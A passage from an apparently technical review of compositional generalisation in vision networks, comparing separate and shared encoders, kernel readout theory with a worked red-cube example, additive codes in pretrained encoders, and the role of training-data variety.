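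Adding stripes greatly reduced the data required. Liang and colleagues measured how many pictures of width $N$ a network needed to get the coordinates right 90% of the time. With spots alone, the number grew roughly as $N^3$, so doubling the width multiplied it by about eight. With stripes added, the network needed about $2N$ stripes and $7N$ spots, or roughly 250 pictures at a width of 28, and doubling the width only doubled the total.

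Part of the benefit may come from the stripes that run through the hole, because its pixels are no longer blank in every training picture. The method also requires pictures that show one factor without the other, as a stripe shows a horizontal position without a vertical one. This is impossible for shape and size, since any picture of a cube also shows its size.

### Other generators with separated inputs

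A divided generator can succeed if its parts match the way the pictures are made. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) studies pictures in which a fixed rule combines separately drawn components, such as one small figure in front of another. It proves that a model that fits the training data exactly will also draw every new combination of components correctly if it uses the same rule, if every state of each component occurs in training, and if the training pictures vary enough to reveal all of each component, including parts that another figure sometimes hides. (The proof also needs technical conditions such as smoothness.) In the experiment, the networks received the true position, shape, size and colour of two figures. The $R^2$ of a single network fell from 0.948 on familiar combinations to −0.500 over all combinations, which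 is worse than always predicting the average. A model with a separate network for each figure, and about the same number of weights in total, scored 0.957 and 0.951. The condition that training pictures reveal all of each component is not strictly necessary, since a variant that violated it still scored 0.979 over all combinations. Each component is a whole figure, so the guarantee does not cover a figure whose own shape and colour never occurred together in training.

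The training objective can matter as much as the architecture. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained image generators on four of the eight combinations of two shapes, two colours and two sizes, with the factor values as input. The hardest test combination differed from every training combination in at least two factors. DiT, a diffusion model that predicts continuous numbers, drew it correctly 96.9% of the time, compared with 0.7% for MaskGIT, which picks each piece of the picture from a fixed list of codes. When Farid and colleagues changed one design choice at a time, switching from discrete to continuous predictions produced most of the improvement. The switch raised accuracy from 6.2% to 46.9% in a pair of models that generate a picture piece by piece. DiT's accuracy fell to 48.4% when text descriptions replaced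 the factor values, and to 1.6% when some descriptions left out a factor. Farid and colleagues did not establish why continuous objectives help. Such an objective is not enough by itself, since the networks of Liang and colleagues also predicted continuous pixel values and still failed.

### A readout on a fixed code

A classifier does not have to draw anything, but it too has to learn from a limited set of combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out mathematically what it can learn from a code $\phi(x)$ that never changes. Training adjusts only a linear readout, whose weights start at zero. Many settings of these weights may fit the training data exactly, and gradient descent finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. The prediction for a new input then depends only on how similar its code is to the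 code of each training example:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x, x') = \phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')$$

The similarity function $K$ is the *kernel*, and training determines the numbers $\alpha_i$.

Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many factors they share. A red cube is then exactly as similar to a blue cube as to a red sphere. A code with one neuron for each shape and one for each colour has this property. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, the output of a random network that receives such a code has it too.

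Under this assumption, every prediction is a sum of values, one for each part of the input and one for each combination of parts that occurred in training. With two factors, the prediction for a training combination is

$$f(z_1, z_2) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2)$$

while a new combination gets only $f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2)$. With three factors, a new combination also gets a value for each pair that occurred in training. This resembles the distinction that Camposampiero and colleagues draw between $c = 2$, where every pair is familiar, and $c = 1$, where some pairs are not.

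The theorem rules out some tasks. Suppose a model has to learn which items belong to the same hidden group, and training shows that A matches B and B matches C. Whether A matches C depends on the pair, so no sum of separate values for A and C can give the right answers in general. Naming an attribute is easier because the correct answer depends on only one factor. A suitable sum therefore always exists, but training may not find it.

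### The red cube in numbers

A grid of two shapes and two colours is enough to show what can go wrong. The task is to tell cubes (+1) from spheres (−1). Training has a green sphere, a red sphere and a green cube, and the test is a red cube. Let two pictures have a similarity of $a$ for each factor they share, plus $b$ if they share both. A picture's similarity to itself is then $s = 2a + b$, and the three training pictures, in that order, have the similarities and targets

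$$K = \begin{pmatrix} s & a & a \\ a & s & 0 \\ a & 0 & s \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -1 \\ +1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The red cube has a similarity of 0 to the green sphere and $a$ to each of the others. An exact fit requires $K\alpha = y$. Adding the second and third rows gives $2a\alpha_1 + s(\alpha_2 + \alpha_3) = 0$, and combining this with the first row gives $\alpha_2 + \alpha_3 = 2a/(s^2 - 2a^2)$. The prediction for the red cube is therefore

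$$a(\alpha_2 + \alpha_3) = \frac{2a^2}{(2a+b)^2 - 2a^2}$$

This is 1, the correct value, if $b = 0$, and 2/7, or about 0.29, if $b = a$. The table splits the predictions into the values that the theorem describes.

| Value attached to | b = 0 | b = a |
|---|---|---|
| sphere | −1 | −0.62 |
| cube | +1 | +0.48 |
| green | 0 | +0.05 |
| red | 0 | −0.19 |
| green sphere, as a pair | 0 | −0.43 |
| red sphere, as a pair | 0 | −0.19 |
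| green cube, as a pair | 0 | +0.48 |
| **Prediction for the red cube** | **+1** | **+0.29** |

In the last column, the values for each training picture still add up to exactly −1 or +1. But nearly half of the answer for the green cube comes from the feature for the pair "green cube", which doesn't help with a red cube. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorisation leak*. It occurs because spreading an answer over several features keeps the sum of squared weights small, so the readout uses the pair features even though a rule based on shape alone would fit.

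The value for red is a separate problem. The only red object in training is a sphere, so redness counts as evidence against a cube. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this *shortcut bias*, the tendency to use a correlation that holds in training but not in the test.

Removing the red sphere from training isolates the leak, because colour then never varies. The prediction for a red cube becomes $a/(a+b)$. If $b = a$, this is 0.5, and adding a correctly labelled red sphere reduces it to 0.29. Dasgupta and colleagues found the same effect in trained networks.

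The prediction in this example always has the right sign, so a classifier that uses only the sign would still output "cube", but the smaller margin makes it easier for noise to change the output. The sign can be wrong if colour affects similarity more than shape does. With contributions of 1 for a shared shape, 3 for a shared colour and 3 for an exact match, the same calculation gives −0.09. Such an imbalance is one possible reason some networks in Dasgupta's tests scored below chance.

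### The leak and the shortcut in deep networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld measured the leak with an addition task, in which each of two items has a hidden number from −4 to 4 and the target is their sum. Training includes every pair in which at least one item comes from a small set of $p$ items. If the numbers in this set average zero, the prediction for a new pair is the true sum multiplied by

$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}$$

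where $S = a/(2a+b)$ is the share of the code that each single factor accounts for. It is 0.5 if the code has no pair features. At $S = 0.4$ with $p = 1$, the factor $m$ is 2/3, so a pair with a true sum of 6 gets a prediction of 4. With $p = 4$, it rises to 0.89. More varied training reduces the leak but does not remove it.

To test this on deep networks, Lippl and Stachenfeld replaced the items with images. Convolutional networks received pairs of handwritten digits, while residual networks and vision transformers received pairs of small photographs. The predictions for new pairs were again too close to zero and roughly proportional to the true sums. They improved when training covered more combinations, as the formula predicts. They also improved when the two images were further apart, which in the convolutional networks made the code less specific to particular pairs.

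The shortcut was more damaging in a task with three factors. One factor, the context, determines which of the other two, the features, decides the category. In the hardest version, training omits every case in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. The context alone then predicts the correct category in two thirds of the training cases but the wrong one in all the omitted cases. All three kinds of deep network scored below chance on this version. They scored above chance when training omitted fewer combinations, which made the context less predictive.

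The theory describes these networks only approximately. In the convolutional networks, the kernel changed substantially during training, so the code was not fixed, and the size of the leak did not follow the formula exactly. The theory also fits codes from real disentangling methods less well. In 1,800 disentangling models trained on dSprites, Lippl and Stachenfeld found that the similarity between two pictures depended only partly on how many factors they shared. Averaged over many tasks, the predictions were still close to sums of values, but models whose codes were less pair-specific did not make smaller errors on the addition task.

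### What a fixed code implies for separate encoders

Lippl and Stachenfeld do not compare shared and separate encoders, but a simple argument extends their setting to that comparison. Suppose that a fixed code feeds one linear readout for each attribute, and that training minimises the squared error. If the rows of $\Phi$ are the codes of the training pictures, $w_i$ the readout weights for attribute $i$ and $y_i$ its targets, the total loss is

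$$\sum_i \lVert \Phi w_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

No weight appears in more than one term, so minimising the sum is the same as minimising each term separately. The prediction for attribute $i$ is

$$f_i(x) = k(x)^{\top} K^{-1} y_i$$

where $k(x)$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the training pictures. The targets for the other attributes do not appear in the formula. Joint training and separate training therefore give identical predictions for each attribute, on new combinations as well as familiar ones. Giving each attribute its own copy of the encoder would change nothing.

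Any gain from separating the weights must therefore come from how the encoders learn their features. Apart from the effects of its different readout and other details, ED can outperform the shared ResNet-18 only because encoders that each train on one attribute learn different features from an encoder that trains on all of them.

The red cube example suggests how this could happen. Suppose training can change how much each factor contributes to similarity, while the contribution of exact pairs stays at 1. The table gives the predictions for the red cube when both shape and colour are learned from the same three training pictures. The correct value is 1 in each case.

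| Contribution of shape | Contribution of colour | Prediction for shape | Prediction for colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Two separate encoders could each emphasise their own attribute and reach 0.64 on both. A shared code has to use one row of the table for both readouts, so it either reaches 0.47 on both or does well on one and worse on the other. This is only an illustration, since a shape encoder may not learn to emphasise shape.

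Learning features can overcome some limits of a fixed code. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained small networks on the hidden-group task, which the theorem rules out for their fixed codes. Networks with large initial weights, whose features hardly change in training, failed on new pairs. Those with small initial weights learned units that responded identically to all items in a group and generalised correctly. But similar networks still failed the hardest version of the context task, so learning features did not remove the shortcut.

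A good code also does not have to separate the attributes. If the pair features in the example contributed nothing, both predictions would be exactly 1 whatever the balance between shape and colour, and a shared encoder would do as well as two separate ones. This may partly explain the results of Uselis and colleagues with linearly structured codes.

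## How far shared networks get without separate encoders

A shared network can classify most unseen combinations correctly if its training images cover enough of the others. With the number of training images held fixed, a shared ResNet-50 averaged 66.0% accuracy on unseen combinations of digit and colour when each digit had appeared in four of ten colours, and 95.1% when each had appeared in eight. Adding images of the same combinations helped little. The networks that generalised well also had codes that were sums of separate contributions from each attribute.

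### A grid with adjustable gaps

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the number of training images from the number of different combinations in them, which usually grow together. Their grids have two attributes with $n$ values each, and every value appears in $k$ training combinations, so training covers $n \times k$ of the $n^2$ cells. Other properties, such as position, vary freely and have no labels.

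The hard case is $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, where the training set covers six of the nine combinations, in the same pattern as the grid with the missing red cube. A ResNet-50 with one linear head per attribute scored close to 100% on these familiar combinations. On the three missing ones, accuracy fell by 3% to 17% for at least one attribute in each image set and by 27% to 95% for the rest.

Digit recognition accuracy fell by about 78%, to roughly 22%, which is worse than guessing among three digits. The misleading correlation between the attributes would explain this, since a network that uses colour to predict the digit rules out the correct digit in the test.

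The results were much better on larger grids with more cells filled. Each score below is the average accuracy on the two attributes, which is more lenient than exact-match accuracy. All the networks trained on 60,000 images.

| Image set | Combinations per value | Share of the grid in training | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 4 of 10 | 40% | 66.0% | 71.0% |
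| Coloured digits | 8 of 10 | 80% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| FSprites (irregular drawn shapes) | 13 of 14 | 93% | 80.1% | 66.0% |

Variety was not enough on the irregular shapes, where the ResNet-50 still got about a fifth of the answers wrong even though only one cell in each row and column was missing. The scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on the test combinations. In the pair tests of Camposampiero and colleagues, choosing networks this way raised scores by about nine points on average.

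Accuracy also rose when $n$ increased and $k$ stayed the same, even though training then covered a smaller share of the grid. With $k = 2$, the colour always narrows the digit to two candidates, which is a more useful clue among ten digits than among three, so a weaker correlation cannot explain the rise. The study does not establish the cause.

### More images of the same combinations

Uselis and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size alone by keeping $n = 3$ and $k = 1$ while increasing the training set from 7,500 images to 30,000, or up to 120,000 for two of the image sets. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones.

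This test is too severe to be very informative. At $k = 1$ every cube is red, every sphere is green and so on, so the labels "cube" and "red" always occur together. Nothing in the training data indicates which head should respond to shape and which to colour, and more images with the same pairings would not help.

A fairer version used photographs from MPI3D at $k = 2$, where each shape appears in two colours. Adding more images again did not improve results, but adding more values or combinations did. D'Amario and colleagues also saw no improvement in their digit experiments when they used ten times as many examples, and Madan and colleagues had also found variety more useful than similarity to the test pictures.

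Image generators show a similar pattern. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that generators became more accurate on unseen combinations when a fixed number of training images covered more combinations, but not when there were more images per combination. Larger training sets did improve accuracy on unseen combinations in *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), which trained generators on 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 images of scenes with several objects. The gains were limited, though, and accuracy fell quickly as more combinations were missing from the training set.

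### Codes that add up

A code is *linearly factored* if it is the sum of one vector for each attribute value:

$$z(\text{red cube}) = u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}}$$

The same $u_{\text{red}}$ appears in the code of every red object, and the same $u_{\text{cube}}$ in the code of every cube. The code of an unseen combination then follows from three familiar ones:

$$z(\text{red cube}) = z(\text{green cube}) + z(\text{red sphere}) - z(\text{green sphere})$$

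The vectors for "green" and "sphere" cancel on the right-hand side because each is added once and subtracted once. The table applies this to two made-up codes with two numbers each.

| Picture | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Green sphere | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Green cube | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Red sphere | (0, 1) | (−1.5, 1) |
| **Red cube (unseen)** | **(2, 1)** | **(0.5, 1)** |

Both codes are linearly factored, but an ordinary classifier succeeds only with code A. Gradient descent on the usual classification loss tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes. If the shape head trains on the first three pictures, that boundary is the same for both codes, and a first number above 1 means "cube". The red cube's first number is 2 in code A, so the head classifies it correctly, but it is 0.5 in code B, so the head classifies it as a sphere.

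The difference is the angle between the colour change and the shape change. In code A, changing an object's colour moves its code at right angles to the change from sphere to cube, but in code B, turning an object red also moves its code back towards the spheres.

A classifier that works out the vectors explicitly could handle both codes. Uselis and colleagues prove that if a code is linearly factored and its vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to construct a linear classifier that is correct on the whole grid. The method averages the codes of each training combination, solves a set of equations for the vectors, and adds the vectors to get the codes of the missing combinations. For ten digits and ten colours, 20 of the 100 combinations would be enough.

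The proof counts $2n$ independent equations for the $2n$ vectors, but only $2n - 1$ are independent, because alternately adding and subtracting the equations gives zero. This is harmless, because adding a constant to every digit vector and subtracting it from every colour vector leaves all the sums unchanged, and the missing equation would only have fixed that constant. The training combinations must link all the values together, as the three cells in the example do. At $k = 1$ there are no links, so the equations cannot separate "red" from "cube".

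### How much variety training needs

Real networks need far more than two combinations per value, because they also have to learn a linearly factored code. Uselis and colleagues measured how close networks came to such a code by rebuilding each image's code as the sum of its attribute vectors and calculating $R^2$, the share of the variation in the codes that these sums reproduce. They also trained a new linear readout on images of all the combinations to test whether the code contained the attributes at all. The table summarises three ranges they describe.

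| Share of combinations in training | New readout, trained on all combinations | Original heads on unseen combinations | Form of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | below 80% | about chance | entangled |
| 25% to 75% | 100% | 60% to 80% | partly additive |
| Over 75% | 100% | above 90% on most image sets | $R^2$ above 0.8, attributes nearly at right angles |

In the middle range, a new readout can recover the attributes perfectly, so the encoder has kept all the information about them. The original heads fail because the encoder does not place the codes of unseen combinations where those heads can decode them correctly. Montero and colleagues found the same kind of misplacement in autoencoders.

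These results show that a single set of shared weights can learn an additive code without any penalty or architecture designed to produce it. Additive structure and accuracy increased together as the data became more varied, so the results cannot show that one causes the other.

### Three requirements for a fixed encoder

In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues start from the other end. They suppose that a model already generalises to every combination and ask what its code must look like. The encoder stays fixed, and only linear heads train on top of it, each time on a different subset of the combinations. The model has to meet three requirements:

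- *Divisibility*: for every combination of values, some code exists that the heads would classify as that combination.
- *Transferability*: heads trained on any permitted subset classify the whole grid correctly.
- *Stability*: heads trained on any two permitted subsets give the same probabilities for every picture.

The second requirement implies the first, but Uselis and colleagues list the first separately because it sets a minimum size for the code. With $m$ attributes, a code needs at least $m$ numbers, however many values each attribute has. When they optimised codes directly with the standard cross-entropy loss, about $m$ numbers were usually enough. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 numbers for at most six attributes, so shared networks are unlikely to fail for lack of space in the code.

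The main theorem covers attributes with two values each. The permitted subsets are either all those with one more than half of the combinations, or all those made of one starting picture plus, for each attribute, a picture that differs from it only in that attribute. With two attributes, both rules permit any three of the four combinations. The theorem states that a model that meets all three requirements must have a linearly factored code in which changes in different attributes are at right angles.

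The red cube example shows the idea behind the proof. The boundary with the widest margin is perpendicular to the shortest line between the cubes and the spheres. Stability requires the same boundary whichever of the four pictures is missing, so that line must always have the same direction and length. This is possible only if a single shift turns the two spheres into the two cubes and is at right angles to the line joining the two colours. The shift must also match each sphere with the cube of its own colour, because otherwise no linear head could tell red from green. Having the same shift for both colours is what makes a code linearly factored. Code B is not stable, because its boundary moves from 1 to −0.5 if the green sphere is missing instead of the red cube.

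The reverse is also true under the same conditions, so a code with this structure is enough for generalisation.

This argument depends heavily on stability. Without it, a model can classify every combination correctly with a representation that is far from additive, and Uselis and colleagues construct examples with an $R^2$ as low as 0.32. They call stability an idealisation, since a useful model might give slightly different probabilities after retraining and still be right every time. The claim in their paper's title that compositional generalisation "requires" linear, orthogonal representations applies only under their strict definition.

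The fixed encoder is another limitation. Encoders normally train once, on one set of images, and the theorem does not cover how they could learn the right code.

Separate encoders would meet the condition automatically if each ignored the other attributes. Placing their codes side by side gives

$$(z_{\text{shape}}, z_{\text{colour}}) = (z_{\text{shape}}, 0) + (0, z_{\text{colour}})$$

which is a sum of two parts at right angles. A shared network can have the same geometry in a rotated form, with every neuron contributing to both attributes. On this account, the advantage of separate weights is that they make a suitable code easier to learn, since the condition itself does not mention weights.

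### CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Large pretrained encoders were trained on far more varied images than the networks above, so they might already have additive codes. SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from captioned images, while the DINO models learn from images alone.

In 2025, Uselis and colleagues calculated attribute vectors for several such encoders, using two combinations for each attribute value. In every image set, the best encoder exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one attribute, but no encoder was perfect throughout. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 did best on attributes such as shape, size and orientation.

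They then trained small readouts on the frozen codes, using different shares of the combinations. These are the accuracies on FSprites, for readouts with two hidden layers:

| Frozen encoder | 25% of combinations | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| Large vision transformer, DINO | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
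| Large vision transformer, CLIP | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |

The ResNet-50 trained from scratch on 93% of the combinations scored 80.1%. Pretraining on ImageNet labels added only two points, and Camposampiero and colleagues found that it made networks worse. Pretraining the same architecture with DINO added twelve points, so the method of pretraining seems to matter a great deal. But even the best encoder lost 25 points when the readout was trained on a quarter of the combinations instead of 93%, so the readout still needed varied training data.

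The 2026 study by Uselis and colleagues tested more than two dozen encoders on three image sets with four to seven attributes: dSprites with added colours, photographs from MPI3D, and realistic renderings of animals from PUG-Animal. Sums of attribute vectors reproduced the encoders' codes moderately well, with an $R^2$ of 0.4 to 0.6. Every encoder scored higher on each image set than an untrained network, which scored 0.12 to 0.42.

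Before computing these figures, they discarded everything in the codes that the heads did not use and then gave the remaining directions equal variance, because otherwise one prominent attribute could dominate the score. In a constructed example where the code contained nothing about the second attribute, $R^2$ was 0.991 before this correction and 0.564 after it.

The encoders came closer to meeting the other condition, that the directions of different attributes be at right angles. The average cosine between these directions was about 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 means a right angle. The untrained network averaged 0.32.

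Encoders with more additive codes were also more accurate on combinations left out of the heads' training. This trend held on all three image sets, whether the heads were trained on 0.1% of the combinations, 99.9%, or shares in between, though it flattened where accuracy was already near its maximum. It also appeared on images of unusual adjective-noun pairings when captions replaced the trained heads.

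Uselis and colleagues plot the relationship and suggest using $R^2$ as a practical test of how well an encoder will generalise. But better encoders may differ from worse ones in many ways besides additivity. The attribute vectors are also averages over the whole grid, so calculating them requires images of the combinations that are supposed to be missing. Those combinations were missing only from the heads' training data, and an encoder trained on images from the web may already have been trained on similar ones.

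### Larger networks and more tasks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, are more optimistic about shared networks. They trained plain fully connected networks on families of related tasks. In the main family, each task defines a small network through a weighted sum of a few weight matrices, called modules, chosen from a larger collection. The network being trained receives an input and a description of the task, and has to produce the small network's output. In the second family, it chooses actions in a grid world where several rewards combine. None of the tasks involved classifying images.

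Performance on unseen tasks improved as the task families and the networks grew. The number of training tasks needed for good generalisation grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. With 16 modules, three of them used in each task, networks reached an $R^2$ of 0.95 to 1.00 on unseen tasks for six ways of describing a task.

This is consistent with the finding that more data alone doesn't help, because scaling the data here meant adding different tasks. The networks generalised poorly if a module was missing from training, or if the modules fell into groups that never appeared together. The second failure resembles the problem at $k = 1$, where no training combination links one pair of values to another. Generalisation also suffered when a few modules appeared only rarely.

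Size helped more here than in the image classifiers. Madan and colleagues gained nothing from widening their shared network, and much deeper ResNets gained only a few points in the tests of Camposampiero and colleagues. This may be because extra size helps only once the training data are varied enough. Redhardt and colleagues found steady gains from larger networks when there was enough data, and their families contain many more combinations than a grid of 25 cars and viewpoints.

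A general solution can also be compact. One theorem shows that, for a given precision, the number of neurons it needs grows in proportion to the number of modules. A network that memorised every task would have to grow exponentially with the number of modules per task. As the family of tasks grows, the general solution therefore becomes much simpler than memorising. This may be why training finds it, though the theorem shows only that it exists.

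A linear readout could recover the components of the task from the codes of the networks that generalised, as it could with the pretrained encoders. Networks that failed lost this information in their deeper layers, even when they received the components separately as input. Four text-to-image generators also had to draw scenes such as a panda with melons for eyes. Across types of scene, how well a linear readout could recover the requested components accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success.

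Architecture still made a difference to efficiency, since transformers needed less data than fully connected networks to generalise.

### Shared networks that divide themselves

A shared network might also learn to divide its weights between attributes without anyone assigning them in advance. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) achieved this on a simple numerical task without images. The network receives four numbers, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and has to return four outputs $y_i = f_i(x_i)$, each a different function of its own input.

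An ordinary network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons learned the functions but mixed the four inputs in its hidden layers and separated them again later. Adding random noise of constant strength to the neurons did not change this. When the noise grew with a neuron's activity, as it does in the brain, the connections separated into four groups, one for each function.

Qian and colleagues then replaced the noise with a penalty that has the same effect:

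$$L_{\text{WA}} = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i,j} W_{\ell,ij}^2 \, h_{\ell,j}^2$$

Here $h_{\ell,j}$ is the activity of neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$, and $W_{\ell,ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $i$ in the next layer. Each term is proportional to the noise the connection would pass on if noise grew with activity. Connections between unrelated functions add to this total without improving the output, so training removes them. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises only the weights, did not produce separate groups.

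The penalty also worked in a test where two of the functions depended on mixtures of two inputs. The network formed three groups in its first layer, where it combined those inputs, and four in the later layers. This test is a small step towards images, in which every attribute affects many pixels.

The main drawback is that the penalty still requires a lot of varied data. To separate the functions, the network must learn from examples that each output does not depend on the other inputs. Qian and colleagues estimate that if one function needs $p$ training points, discovering the structure of $D$ functions takes on the order of $D \times p^D$, and in their experiments the requirement did grow exponentially. With $p = 10$ and $D = 4$, that is about 40,000 points, whereas a learner that knew the structure in advance would need about 10.

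The study also does not show that networks divided in this way handle new combinations better. Qian and colleagues tested this on networks that had a separate block for each of two inputs from the start. They trained the networks where both inputs had the same sign and tested them where the signs differed. The divided networks' errors were nearly equal in the two regions, while fully connected networks did much worse where the signs differed. In a related set of runs, about two or three of every 20 divided networks learned a different function that fitted the training region but was wrong elsewhere. Each block received only its own input, whereas every separate encoder in an image classifier receives the whole image.

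Separation can also emerge without a penalty, though in patterns of activity rather than in the connections. Saha and colleagues found such patterns in recurrent networks trained on non-image cognitive tasks and in language models, where grammar and meaning were partly separable. They also tested whether a pretrained network's representation of images could be split into a part for content and a part for style, using pictures of many scenes, each in many artistic styles.

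They measured this by finding each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each part of the code. If the split is good, neighbours in the style part should share the picture's style much more often than neighbours in the content part do, and neighbours in the content part should share its content much more often than neighbours in the style part do. The table gives the ratio of these rates for style and for content in Swin-Base, an image transformer. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

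| How the code may be split | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Between individual neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Between directions at right angles | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Between directions at any angle | 16.1 | 5.3 |

No group of neurons specialised in style, but the representation as a whole separated it well. The best directions were not at right angles, although the theorem of Uselis and colleagues requires right angles for perfectly stable generalisation. Similar splits worked in several other kinds of network. The main exception was ResNets, where none of the splits recovered style well. Most of the comparisons between separate and shared encoders used ResNets.

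Saha and colleagues used labelled pairs of pictures to find the directions. They did not test unseen combinations, so they leave open what this kind of separation means for generalisation.

### Many combinations or labelled attributes

A developer can rely on varied data only if they can obtain enough of it. In the experiments of Uselis and colleagues, shared networks trained from scratch generally exceeded 90% only when training covered more than three quarters of a two-attribute grid. That is over 75 combinations for ten digits in ten colours, and over 2,700 for the full PUG grid of 60 animals and 60 backgrounds. If the code were perfectly additive from the start, 20 and 120 combinations respectively would be enough, so better training methods could in principle greatly reduce the requirement.

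A larger collection of photographs will not necessarily cover every combination of attributes. Uselis and colleagues counted noun-adjective pairs in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images from the web, and found that most possible pairs never occurred. "Melted apple", for example, is rare or absent. Covering more combinations is easier when someone can render or stage the images, but choosing which combinations to add requires knowing the attributes.

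Separate encoders can work with fewer combinations, but each can be trained only with labels for its own attribute. In the classifier experiments, the shared networks trained on the same labels, so separate encoders required no extra labelling. They do need more labels than pretrained encoders such as DINO, which learns its code without labels, and CLIP, which learns from captions. With these, only the small readout needs attribute labels, and it can train on far fewer images than a complete network.

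Separate encoders can also be combined with more varied training data, which improved both separate and shared networks in experiments by Madan and colleagues. The case for separate encoders is strongest when the attributes are labelled but many combinations are unavailable, as at $c = 1$ in tests by Camposampiero and colleagues.
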